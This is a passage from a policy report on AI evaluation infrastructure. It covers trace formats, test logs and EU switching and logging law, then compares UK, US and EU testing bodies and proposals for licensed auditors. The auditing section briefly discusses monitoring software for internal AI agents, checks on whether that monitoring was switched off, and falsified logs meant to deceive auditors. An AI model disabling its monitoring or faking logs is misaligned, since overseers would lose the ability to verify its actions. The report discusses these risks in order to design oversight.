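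Tools can also use the same name for different quantities. Suppose a model receives an input of 10,000 tokens (chunks of text), of which the supplier has 9,000 stored from an earlier call. OpenAI would report 10,000 input tokens, whereas Anthropic, as Holloran explains, would report 1,000 and list the stored ones separately. OpenTelemetry's convention is to record 10,000, so software that copies Anthropic's figure unchanged makes the input look a tenth of its real size.

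### Reading the shared format and writing it

Many vendors can now read OpenTelemetry's AI fields. Datadog accepts version 1.37 and later, whereas its customers previously had to use Datadog's own recording code or label their records by hand. Dynatrace reads the fields without conversion, including evaluation results, and Langfuse translates them into its own data model. AI developers have also started to produce records in this format. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic added OpenTelemetry export to its Claude Platform as a public beta in October.

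A customer that wants to leave also needs tools that write records in the shared format, which they do less consistently. MLflow, an open-source tool for tracking and monitoring models, exports its own private fields unless the customer switches on the shared ones. *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, a May 2026 talk (Groves, 2026), gave the lowest rating to the recording software of Langfuse and OpenInference, a rival set of conventions from Arize. Both used private field names by default, and their adapters replaced shared fields from other software with private ones. Spring AI, a programming framework, used the shared names but stored every number as text.

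Groves works for Datadog, which competes with Langfuse and Arize, and the tools may have changed since May. But a customer can check the complaint by exporting one trace and looking at the field names. Groves recommends doing this whatever a vendor promises, because a mismatched name can make a dashboard show zero without causing an error.

Customers can reduce their dependence on a vendor by putting a collector between their software and the vendor. Honeycomb's *OpenTelemetry Collector Configuration for LLM Observability* (2026) describes how this program receives spans, renames fields, removes sensitive text and sends the result to one or more destinations. A retailer, for example, could send every trace to both its vendor and its own storage, so it would still have its records if the vendor closed.

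### Inspect and a common format for test results

OpenTelemetry is mainly for recording live applications. For tests, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, created an open-source framework called Inspect. An Inspect test combines a dataset of questions, a method the model uses to work through them, and a scorer. To test the refund agent, an evaluator could write 500 test orders, let the agent search an imitation of the shop's database, and score each decision against the current policy.

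Inspect saves each run in a log, with a header that describes the run and samples that contain the individual test cases. Since version 0.3.46, logs have been compact binary files by default, with JSON text as the alternative. The UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files* advises programmers to read logs through Inspect's Python functions because the format varies. The institute's *inspect log* describes a command that prints either kind of log as JSON. The functions and the command both work with free software, so a second evaluator who received the log could examine all 500 decisions without buying anything. Transluce's *Inspect* explains how to load the same files into Docent, its analysis tool.

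Other testing frameworks save their results differently. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) proposes one schema, or set of required and optional fields, for results now scattered across leaderboards, papers, blog posts and log files. The project can convert results from Inspect and two other widely used frameworks, HELM and lm-eval-harness. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, the project's collection covers nearly 5,800 models and 633 benchmarks.

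The schema is stricter about additions than OpenTelemetry. According to Drupal's *[Layer 2] Cross-project result envelope tracking (every_eval_ever 0.2.2 + additional_details)*, developers of the web publishing software Drupal dropped a plan for their own top-level field because the schema forbids undeclared ones. They put the extra information in a slot meant for it, where other tools can safely ignore it. The schema also ties each result to one model. In EvalEval's *Review summary*, the maintainers said they planned to support several models working together in a later, more modular version. Until then, results from a refund agent that passes hard cases to a second model would fit poorly.

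### What a shared format saves the retailer

| Switching cost | Effect of a shared format | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the recording code | Mostly removed | The retailer changes an address and access keys, unless its code depends on private fields |
| Moving test cases | Slightly reduced | Most tools already store them in similar ways |
| Moving stored traces | Reduced | The new vendor can read the fields, but only in traces that still exist |
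| Moving old scores | Reduced | A standard record can hold the score but not everything behind it |
| Rebuilding scoring prompts and judges | Untouched | OpenTelemetry doesn't define how a judge works |
| Keeping the baseline | Barely reduced | The new judge may still score the same answer differently |
| Keeping records for a regulator or court | Reduced | Other software can read the archive after the old account closes |
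| Retraining staff | Untouched | Screens, permissions and review queues still differ |

In the earlier example, the retailer needed ten days of engineering, costing $6,000. If five of those days were spent rebuilding evaluators, as in LayerLens' migration schedule, the retailer would still pay at least $3,000 with a shared format.

The format helps most with stored history if the retailer adopts it early. If a collector has saved its own copy of every trace for two years, the retailer has almost nothing to export. A retailer that waits until it wants to leave has to take whatever the old vendor kept and convert any private fields.

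Scores are harder to move without losing their meaning. OpenTelemetry has a standard record for an evaluation result, with a number, a label and room for an explanation. But to interpret an old score, the retailer would also need to keep the scoring guide, the exact version of the judge model and the text the judge received. A vendor may also refuse to hand over a scoring prompt it wrote.

The retailer could preserve the baseline by rescoring old conversations with the new judge, but only if it had kept their text, which OpenTelemetry does not record by default. A company could follow the standard for two years and have timings and token counts but no text for a judge to score.

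### The EU's right to switch

Since 12 September 2025, the EU Data Act has given customers of "data processing services" the right to move to another provider or to their own servers. The definition covers on-demand access over a network to a shared, scalable pool of computing resources, and recital 81 names software as a service as one of the usual types, so a cloud monitoring product such as LangSmith or Langfuse's hosted version would almost certainly count. A retailer that runs Langfuse on its own servers has no monitoring provider to switch from, but it already holds the records. The Act protects customers in the EU wherever the provider is based, so it would cover a retailer in Dublin but not one that operated only in Manchester.

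Article 25 sets limits that the contract has to respect:

| Stage | Limit |
|---|---|
| Notice from the customer | No more than two months |
| Transition, during which the old vendor must help and keep the service running | No more than 30 days, or up to seven months if the vendor shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible |
| Retrieval of data after the transition | At least 30 days |
| Erasure | After the retrieval period, once the switch has succeeded |

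If the Dublin retailer gave two months' notice on 1 March 2027, the transition would normally finish by the end of May, and the retailer could still retrieve data until the end of June. A vendor that needs longer must say so and give reasons within 14 working days of the request. The customer can also extend the transition once.

These rights improve on standard terms like ClickHouse's, which leave the customer to retrieve its records before the contract ends. The rights would have helped Humanloop's customers less, because the switching rules limit how much notice a vendor can demand from a departing customer but don't set a minimum notice for a vendor that closes its product.

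The vendor must let the customer take its "exportable data", which means the input and output data from the customer's use of the service, including metadata, but not the vendor's trade secrets or intellectual property. Traces clearly qualify. Scores from the retailer's evaluators should too, since they are output from its use of the service. A scoring guide that the retailer wrote is its input, but the vendor could probably withhold the code of a judge that the vendor developed.

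Until the EU lists common standards for a type of service, a software-as-a-service vendor can meet the format requirement with any commonly used, machine-readable format. A JSON file with the vendor's own field names would probably be enough. If the EU lists a standard, vendors of that type of service will have 12 months to become compatible with it. OpenTelemetry's AI conventions would be an awkward choice for that standard while their fields can still change.

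A vendor can currently charge a departing customer no more than the switch costs the vendor. From 12 January 2027 it can't charge for switching at all, including for transferring the data out. The retailer's move still won't be free, because the ban doesn't cover ordinary service fees, penalties for ending a contract early, what the new vendor charges to load old traces, or the retailer's own $6,000 in labour. If the retailer uses two cloud services side by side for the long term, the vendor can still pass on the cost of transferring data between them.

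The European Commission proposed loosening some of these rules in November 2025, in its Digital Omnibus package. For contracts dating from 12 September 2025 or earlier, the proposal would exempt services that the provider has largely adapted to one customer, and services from small and medium-sized providers, from most of the switching duties. Neither exemption would cover services that mainly rent out computing infrastructure. The ban on switching charges would still apply to the exempt services, but providers could put proportionate early termination penalties in fixed-term contracts. Many monitoring vendors are small enough to benefit, so the proposal would matter most to their longest-standing customers, who have the most past data to move.

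### Logs that the AI Act requires

The Data Act helps customers move records they already have. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring that the records exist for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations where the system may pose a risk, monitor it after sale and check how it is operating. For most systems, the Act doesn't specify exactly what the logs must contain. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, the logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

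The six-month minimum for deployers' logs also applies to the provider, the company that supplies the system under its own name. Logs may need to be kept longer to suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially on data protection, can require a different period. If the retailer used an AI system to screen applicants for warehouse jobs, a monitoring plan that deleted traces after 30 or 90 days would not keep them long enough unless the retailer exported them first. Traces with only timings and token counts would also be a weak way to meet Article 12, since they could hardly show that the system was rejecting older applicants.

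These duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. EU lawmakers postponed them from August 2026 and August 2027. Most systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, so some recruitment tools may run for years after 2027 without having to keep logs.

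### When vendors write the standard

Companies that sell monitoring software help write OpenTelemetry's conventions, so they could in theory shape them to suit their own products. Groves notes that version 1.38 adopted evaluation fields first developed for Pydantic AI, a programming framework. That seems harmless, because the fields filled a gap and any competitor can use them. A more worrying possibility is that vendors and their customers' engineers don't need the information a regulator needs. The conventions cover tokens, delays and errors in detail, but the example records Solozobov examined often lacked the information needed to reconstruct a decision.

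Private extensions are harder to judge. According to Langfuse's *LLM Observability via OpenTelemetry*, Langfuse's own fields take precedence over the shared ones when a trace contains both. TrueFoundry, which sells software that routes calls to AI models, writes both its own fields and the shared ones, because the shared conventions have no field for some of what it records, such as the cost in dollars. A customer that leaves TrueFoundry loses little, since other tools can ignore the extra fields, but it would first have to translate its whole history if its recording software had replaced the shared fields.

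Extensions are probably unavoidable while the standard is incomplete, and a ban would stop vendors from trying out fields that might later become standard. Customers can still insist that vendors keep the shared fields when they add private ones, and they have some influence. Greptime cites a survey by the software company Elastic in which 89% of people using OpenTelemetry in live systems called vendors' compliance with it "critical" or "very important". Elastic sells monitoring software, but its figure is consistent with the number of vendors that have adopted the conventions.

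Connecting each new AI framework to the conventions also takes a lot of engineering time, which favours large vendors. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes tests in which AI agents inspect a framework, write the recording code and check its output, while engineers review the plan and the result. If this works well, small vendors and volunteers could support far more frameworks.

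### What outsiders can ask for

The Data Act gives switching rights to the monitoring vendor's customer. A journalist, a researcher or the owner of the cracked kettle can't use them because they have no contract with the vendor. The rules could also leave outsiders with less evidence, because the old vendor has to erase the customer's data after a successful switch. A retailer that moved its tests but left behind two years of refusal records would have a lawful, ordinary reason for no longer having those records.

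Outsiders have some rights under other laws. EU and UK data protection law lets the shopper ask the retailer for a copy of their personal data, which the retailer should normally provide within a month. The copy should include the conversation, if the retailer still has it, and perhaps other parts of the trace that concern the shopper. It wouldn't include the agent's refusals to other customers, so the shopper couldn't find out whether the agent was refusing everyone after 14 days.

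The logs required by the AI Act are mainly for the companies involved and the authorities. Once the duties begin, a national authority can require a provider to hand over the logs it controls, as long as the authority gives its reasons. People affected by certain high-risk decisions can ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role, but this does not entitle them to a copy of the log. The Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data from the largest online platforms, but they have no comparable right to a retailer's refund traces.

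A shared format becomes useful to outsiders once they have gained access to the records by other means. Suppose a consumer regulator ordered 20 retailers to hand over a month of refund traces. If each retailer used a private format, the regulator's staff might have to write 20 converters before comparing the traces. With shared fields, they could use one program for all 20 and spend their time examining the refusals, provided the retailers had recorded the text.

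## Public testing institutes and licensed auditors

Britain, the United States and the EU each have a public body that tests AI models, but only the EU's has the legal power to demand access to a model. The other two need the developer's consent, as METR and Apollo Research do.

### Testing by consent in Britain

According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute grew out of a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The institute is a directorate of the government's science and technology department, so it answers to a minister. In October 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the government announced another £120 million for it. Spread over three years, that would pay for 100 specialists at £400,000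 a year each, including their computing.

Developers have let the institute test important models early. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. It also tested Mythos while Anthropic was withholding the model from general release. Ministers then told business leaders that the institute had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model (Wiggin's *cyber security government publishes open letter to businesses*).

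The institute also publishes research and a free testing framework, Inspect. One of its studies compared the hacking skills of open-weight and closed models. Two recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Other researchers can run the open models themselves and check that half of the comparison.

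### When the White House stepped in

In September 2026, Anthropic stopped giving the institute its newest models. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September that the company had declined to submit its latest model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that by 25 September Anthropic had declined twice in a month.

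Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that the White House's cyber office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models until US officials had tested them. A US official said the aim was to secure American systems first because "they're American companies". Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 and said it was working with the US government to widen access.

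The security argument has some merit, because a model that is good at finding software flaws is dangerous until engineers fix those flaws. But Britain also needed to fix its own systems, and no British law entitled the institute to the model.

The Trump administration reversed its request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models. Asked whether the deal would last, he said a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be clear-eyed (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

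### A US centre that has stopped publishing

The US body is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). Participation is voluntary (Greenberg Traurig, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and officials can't approve or block a launch under the order (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to pre-release reviews.

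The public can see little of this work. The order provides for classified benchmarks, according to *Trump order sets AI security benchmarks* (Mullick, 2026). The White House finalised its testing framework in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the centre as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), a White House office had also recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally.

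Keeping some test questions secret is sensible. A published question about making a nerve agent might help someone make one, and developers could train their models on it. But officials could keep the questions secret and still publish each model's results.

In July, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, announced a separate testing platform that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Keeping those data private would stop developers from training on the questions, but it would also prevent outsiders from checking the questions' quality.

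The government also uses tests from private companies. In October, Scale AI published a benchmark, DualChem, to help agencies judge the risks a model poses in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Meta owns nearly half of Scale AI, and agencies might use DualChem to test both Meta's models and its competitors'.

In June, the House science committee approved a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). The bill would make it harder for a president to close the centre, but its testers would still need access to models.

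### The EU's power to demand a model

The European Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models on the EU market. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, it can demand documents from a developer. It can also test a model if the documents don't show whether the developer is complying, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk across the EU. For these tests, it can require access to the model through a programming interface or to the source code, and it can appoint independent experts to run them.

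Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €40 billion, that would be €1.2 billion.

These powers have limits. The Act may not cover models that a developer uses only for its own research, which are the models most likely to speed up development of the next generation. The Commission must protect trade secrets and doesn't have to publish the results of each test. The AI Office also needs enough experts to use its powers. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many worked on research funding and promoting AI, not on testing.

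### Who designs a joint test, and who runs it

Public institutes also test models together, and Adan and colleagues examined how they divide the work. They coded the published records of all three joint tests by an international network of ten institutes. The tests were a pilot in November 2024, one on languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and one on AI agents in July 2025. For each institute, the table shows how many tests it led, helped to design or ran models for, out of those in which it had a recorded role.

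| Institutes | Led | Designed new parts | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and the United Kingdom | All 3 | All 3 | All 3 |
| Japan and the United States | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Australia | None | Both | Both |
| France | None | Both | 1 of 2 |
| South Korea | None | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| EU AI Office | None | None | 1 of 2 |
| Kenya | None | 1 of 2 | None |
| Canada | None | None | None |

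In every test, the institutes that led also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. In the third test, for example, Kenya's staff wrote ten tasks, with tools, about fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore's institute ran those tasks on its own platform, supplied the scoring guides and led the analysis. The reports don't describe any right or means for Kenya to run the same phishing tasks on a newer model.

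Adan and colleagues divide control over design into two parts. Kenya had content authority, so it supplied tasks within rules set by others. The lead institutes had framework authority, so they decided what counts as harm and how to score it. Automated scorers in the third test disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the scoring model. In most risk categories, the disagreement was worst for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili but had no control over the scorers. The records can't show that this lack of control caused the errors.

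The researchers also classified twelve projects that evaluated AI for African languages, users or institutions by who controlled their design and resources. They started with more than 200 sources, and three people classified each project separately, then agreed on a result. In four projects, outside institutions controlled the computers, data or model access, along with most or all of the design. African teams designed another five but didn't control the resources needed to run or continue the tests. In the last three, African teams led the design and had at least partial control of the resources.

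Only two projects reached the highest level of independence, one by the Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI and the other by South African universities. Teams that controlled only the design reached at most partial independence. In one such project, the research community Masakhane translated two tests into six African languages and ran them on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI supplied free credits and employed several of the authors, and either developer could have ended access.

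Computing power wasn't always the obstacle. Sunbird used high-end processors for only about 20 hours. Researchers in Barcelona used one ordinary graphics card to test a medical AI system on scans from five African countries, but there is no record of the African hospitals taking part in the design or analysis.

Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the link between controlling resources and being independent is partly circular, because their definition of independence includes the ability to run and repeat tests. They used only public documents, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. The pilot's report names only its three leaders, so the other seven institutes' roles are unknown. Canada, a rich country, has no recorded model runs either, and documents can't show whether Canada and Kenya chose that role. Two of the joint tests also appear among the twelve African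 projects, so the two parts of the study overlap.

Even with these limits, the study gives good reason to doubt that a government can get independent evidence just by joining a testing network. The government would also need its own access to the models and permission to rerun the tests.

### Private auditors with a public supervisor

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors, both companies and nonprofits, do most of the auditing. They would check whether a developer's safety and security claims are true and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally.

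Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a minimum for all developers of advanced models. They want the leading developers to soon reach level 2, where auditors see more non-public information, rely less on what the company tells them and look at risks across the company. Nobody can yet carry out audits at levels 3 and 4. At level 4, an auditor could rule out any deception serious enough to change the audit's conclusions.

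Suppose a developer says that software monitors everything its internal AI agents do. A level 1 auditor might test the monitoring software and read the developer's description of how staff use it. A level 2 auditor might also inspect logs and ask engineers whether anyone had ever switched the software off. A level 4 auditor would have to make sure the developer hadn't prepared a false set of logs.

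Several of the proposed rules deal with conflicts of interest. All developers would use standard contract terms, so none could look for an auditor willing to accept weak ones. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and people would have to wait before moving between developers and auditors in either direction. The waiting period would cover people who leave an auditor for a developer, a move that the AI Evaluator Forum's checklist question about current jobs doesn't cover.

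Each audit finding would also come with the conditions under which it was valid, and would lapse automatically once they no longer held. If a developer replaced the model behind its monitoring software, for example, it could no longer advertise last month's result.

Outsiders might see only a summary or a redacted report, while the full version goes to the board, executives and, in some cases, a regulator. If a regulator had received METR's full report on Anthropic, someone in government could have examined the evidence that Liam Byrne's committee requested.

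Brundage and colleagues also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that inspects US company auditors. It would inspect AI evaluators and could withdraw their accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards.

Payment is the least developed part of the scheme. Brundage and colleagues say the field should urgently explore ways to make auditors depend less on the companies they audit, but their main recommendations don't specify a replacement for the client-pays model. Several of the 48 authors work for organisations that could carry out the audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They have relevant experience but would also gain from the demand the scheme would create.

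### Licences and legal protection

A government could also license private verifiers and reward developers that pass their checks. In 2025, California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced such a bill, SB 813. An early version would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by their models. The legislature did not pass the bill that year.

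Legal protection would give developers a reason to volunteer for checks, but it would also make a lenient verifier more valuable. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance of losing a $1 billion lawsuit, and a certificate would fully protect it. The certificate is then worth 0.02 × $1 billion, or $20 million. If verifiers charge $2 million, the developer would pay several times as much for one that was sure to certify it. The state could deter leniency by withdrawing licences, but only if it inspected the verifiers' work and enough licensed verifiers would remain afterwards.

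Protection from lawsuits could also reduce what the public learns. People who sue a company can often obtain its internal records through the court. If a certificate discouraged lawsuits or ended them early, those records would stay private.

### Paying from a common fund

The licensing and audit schemes would both work better if developers didn't directly pay the organizations that check them. Gujarat combined its central fund for pollution auditors with random assignment and repeat measurements, and a common fund for AI evaluation would need similar safeguards.

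The cost would be small for the largest developers. The White House Accord might require about 144 embedded evaluators, who would cost $72 million a year at $500,000 each. If the six companies that signed it had combined AI revenue of $120 billion (an invented figure), a levy of 0.06% of that revenue would cover the cost.

A voluntary fund would be fragile. If one company with half of that revenue left after a critical report, the fund would lose $36 million a year, and evaluators would know this when they wrote the report. A mandatory levy would remove that threat. US law already makes listed companies pay for the board that inspects their auditors.

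But evaluators with a guaranteed income would still need a developer's permission to see its training data, unless the same law gave them a right to it. Whoever ran the fund would also have considerable power, since they would choose the evaluators. If developers appointed most of the fund's managers, those managers might favour evaluators whom developers liked.

### Comparing the options

| Option | Access to models | Expertise | Funding | Freedom to publish | Main risk of capture |
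|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Voluntary | Experienced technical team | Taxes | Publishes research, but as part of a government department | Needs developers' goodwill |
| US centre | Voluntary | Very small staff | Taxes | Has stopped publishing its research | Direction by the White House |
| EU AI Office | Required by law for models on the EU market | Can appoint outside experts | EU budget | Must protect trade secrets | Political pressure over trade or investment |
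| Licensed auditors paid by developers | By contract, unless a law requires it | Can offer market salaries | Fees from developers | Depends on standard terms | Developers choose lenient auditors |
| Licensed auditors paid by a levy | By contract, unless a law requires it | Can offer market salaries | Compulsory levy | Depends on the law and standard terms | Developers influence the fund |

The EU has the strongest legal access, while Britain's institute has more experience of testing new models before release. A law could combine legal access with testing experience by giving a public body the right to access a model and letting it hire private evaluators. The EU's power to appoint independent experts already allows this. Under that power, METR could examine a model without the developer's permission, although the European Commission would set METR's task.

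### The case against public testing

Public testers depend on government support rather than developers' money, so politics can quickly interfere with their work. In autumn 2026, the White House kept new models from British testers for a time, and by then the US centre had stopped publishing research. A private evaluator with several donors would be harder for a government to silence, but like the public testers, it would have no legal right of access to models.

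Governments also want their AI industries to succeed. The British package that gave the institute £120 million added £60 million to a fund that invests in British AI companies. It also included a new biosecurity laboratory, for which OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The laboratory is separate from the institute, so the credits don't pay for testing. But if a minister received a damaging test result for one of those companies, they would have a reason to worry about the partnership.

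People move between governments and developers as well. Sunak, who created the institute, later sought approval to become a senior adviser to Anthropic. In *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, an official committee noted that he had been the driving force behind the 2023 AI safety summit and had made many decisions affecting the industry. He had left office before taking the job and no longer had authority over the institute. Serving officials who hope for similar jobs are a greater concern, and cooling-off periods could reduce their temptation to favor developers.

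Public institutes also struggle to match industry pay. In 2025 the UK institute advertised senior research jobs at up to about £145,000, which is high for the civil service but far below what leading developers pay. Some experts will accept less to work in public service or to study many companies' models. A levy could help a public body compete if the law also exempted it from civil service pay limits.

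The risk of relying on a single public tester is harder to fix with money. If its main test for dangerous hacking skills were faulty, every model could pass, and developers could quote the official result. Suppose each tester misses a dangerous ability 20% of the time. Two testers working independently would both miss it only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If they used the same faulty questions, they would both miss it close to 20% of the time. A second institute or a private evaluator therefore adds most when it writes its own questions and runs the model itself.
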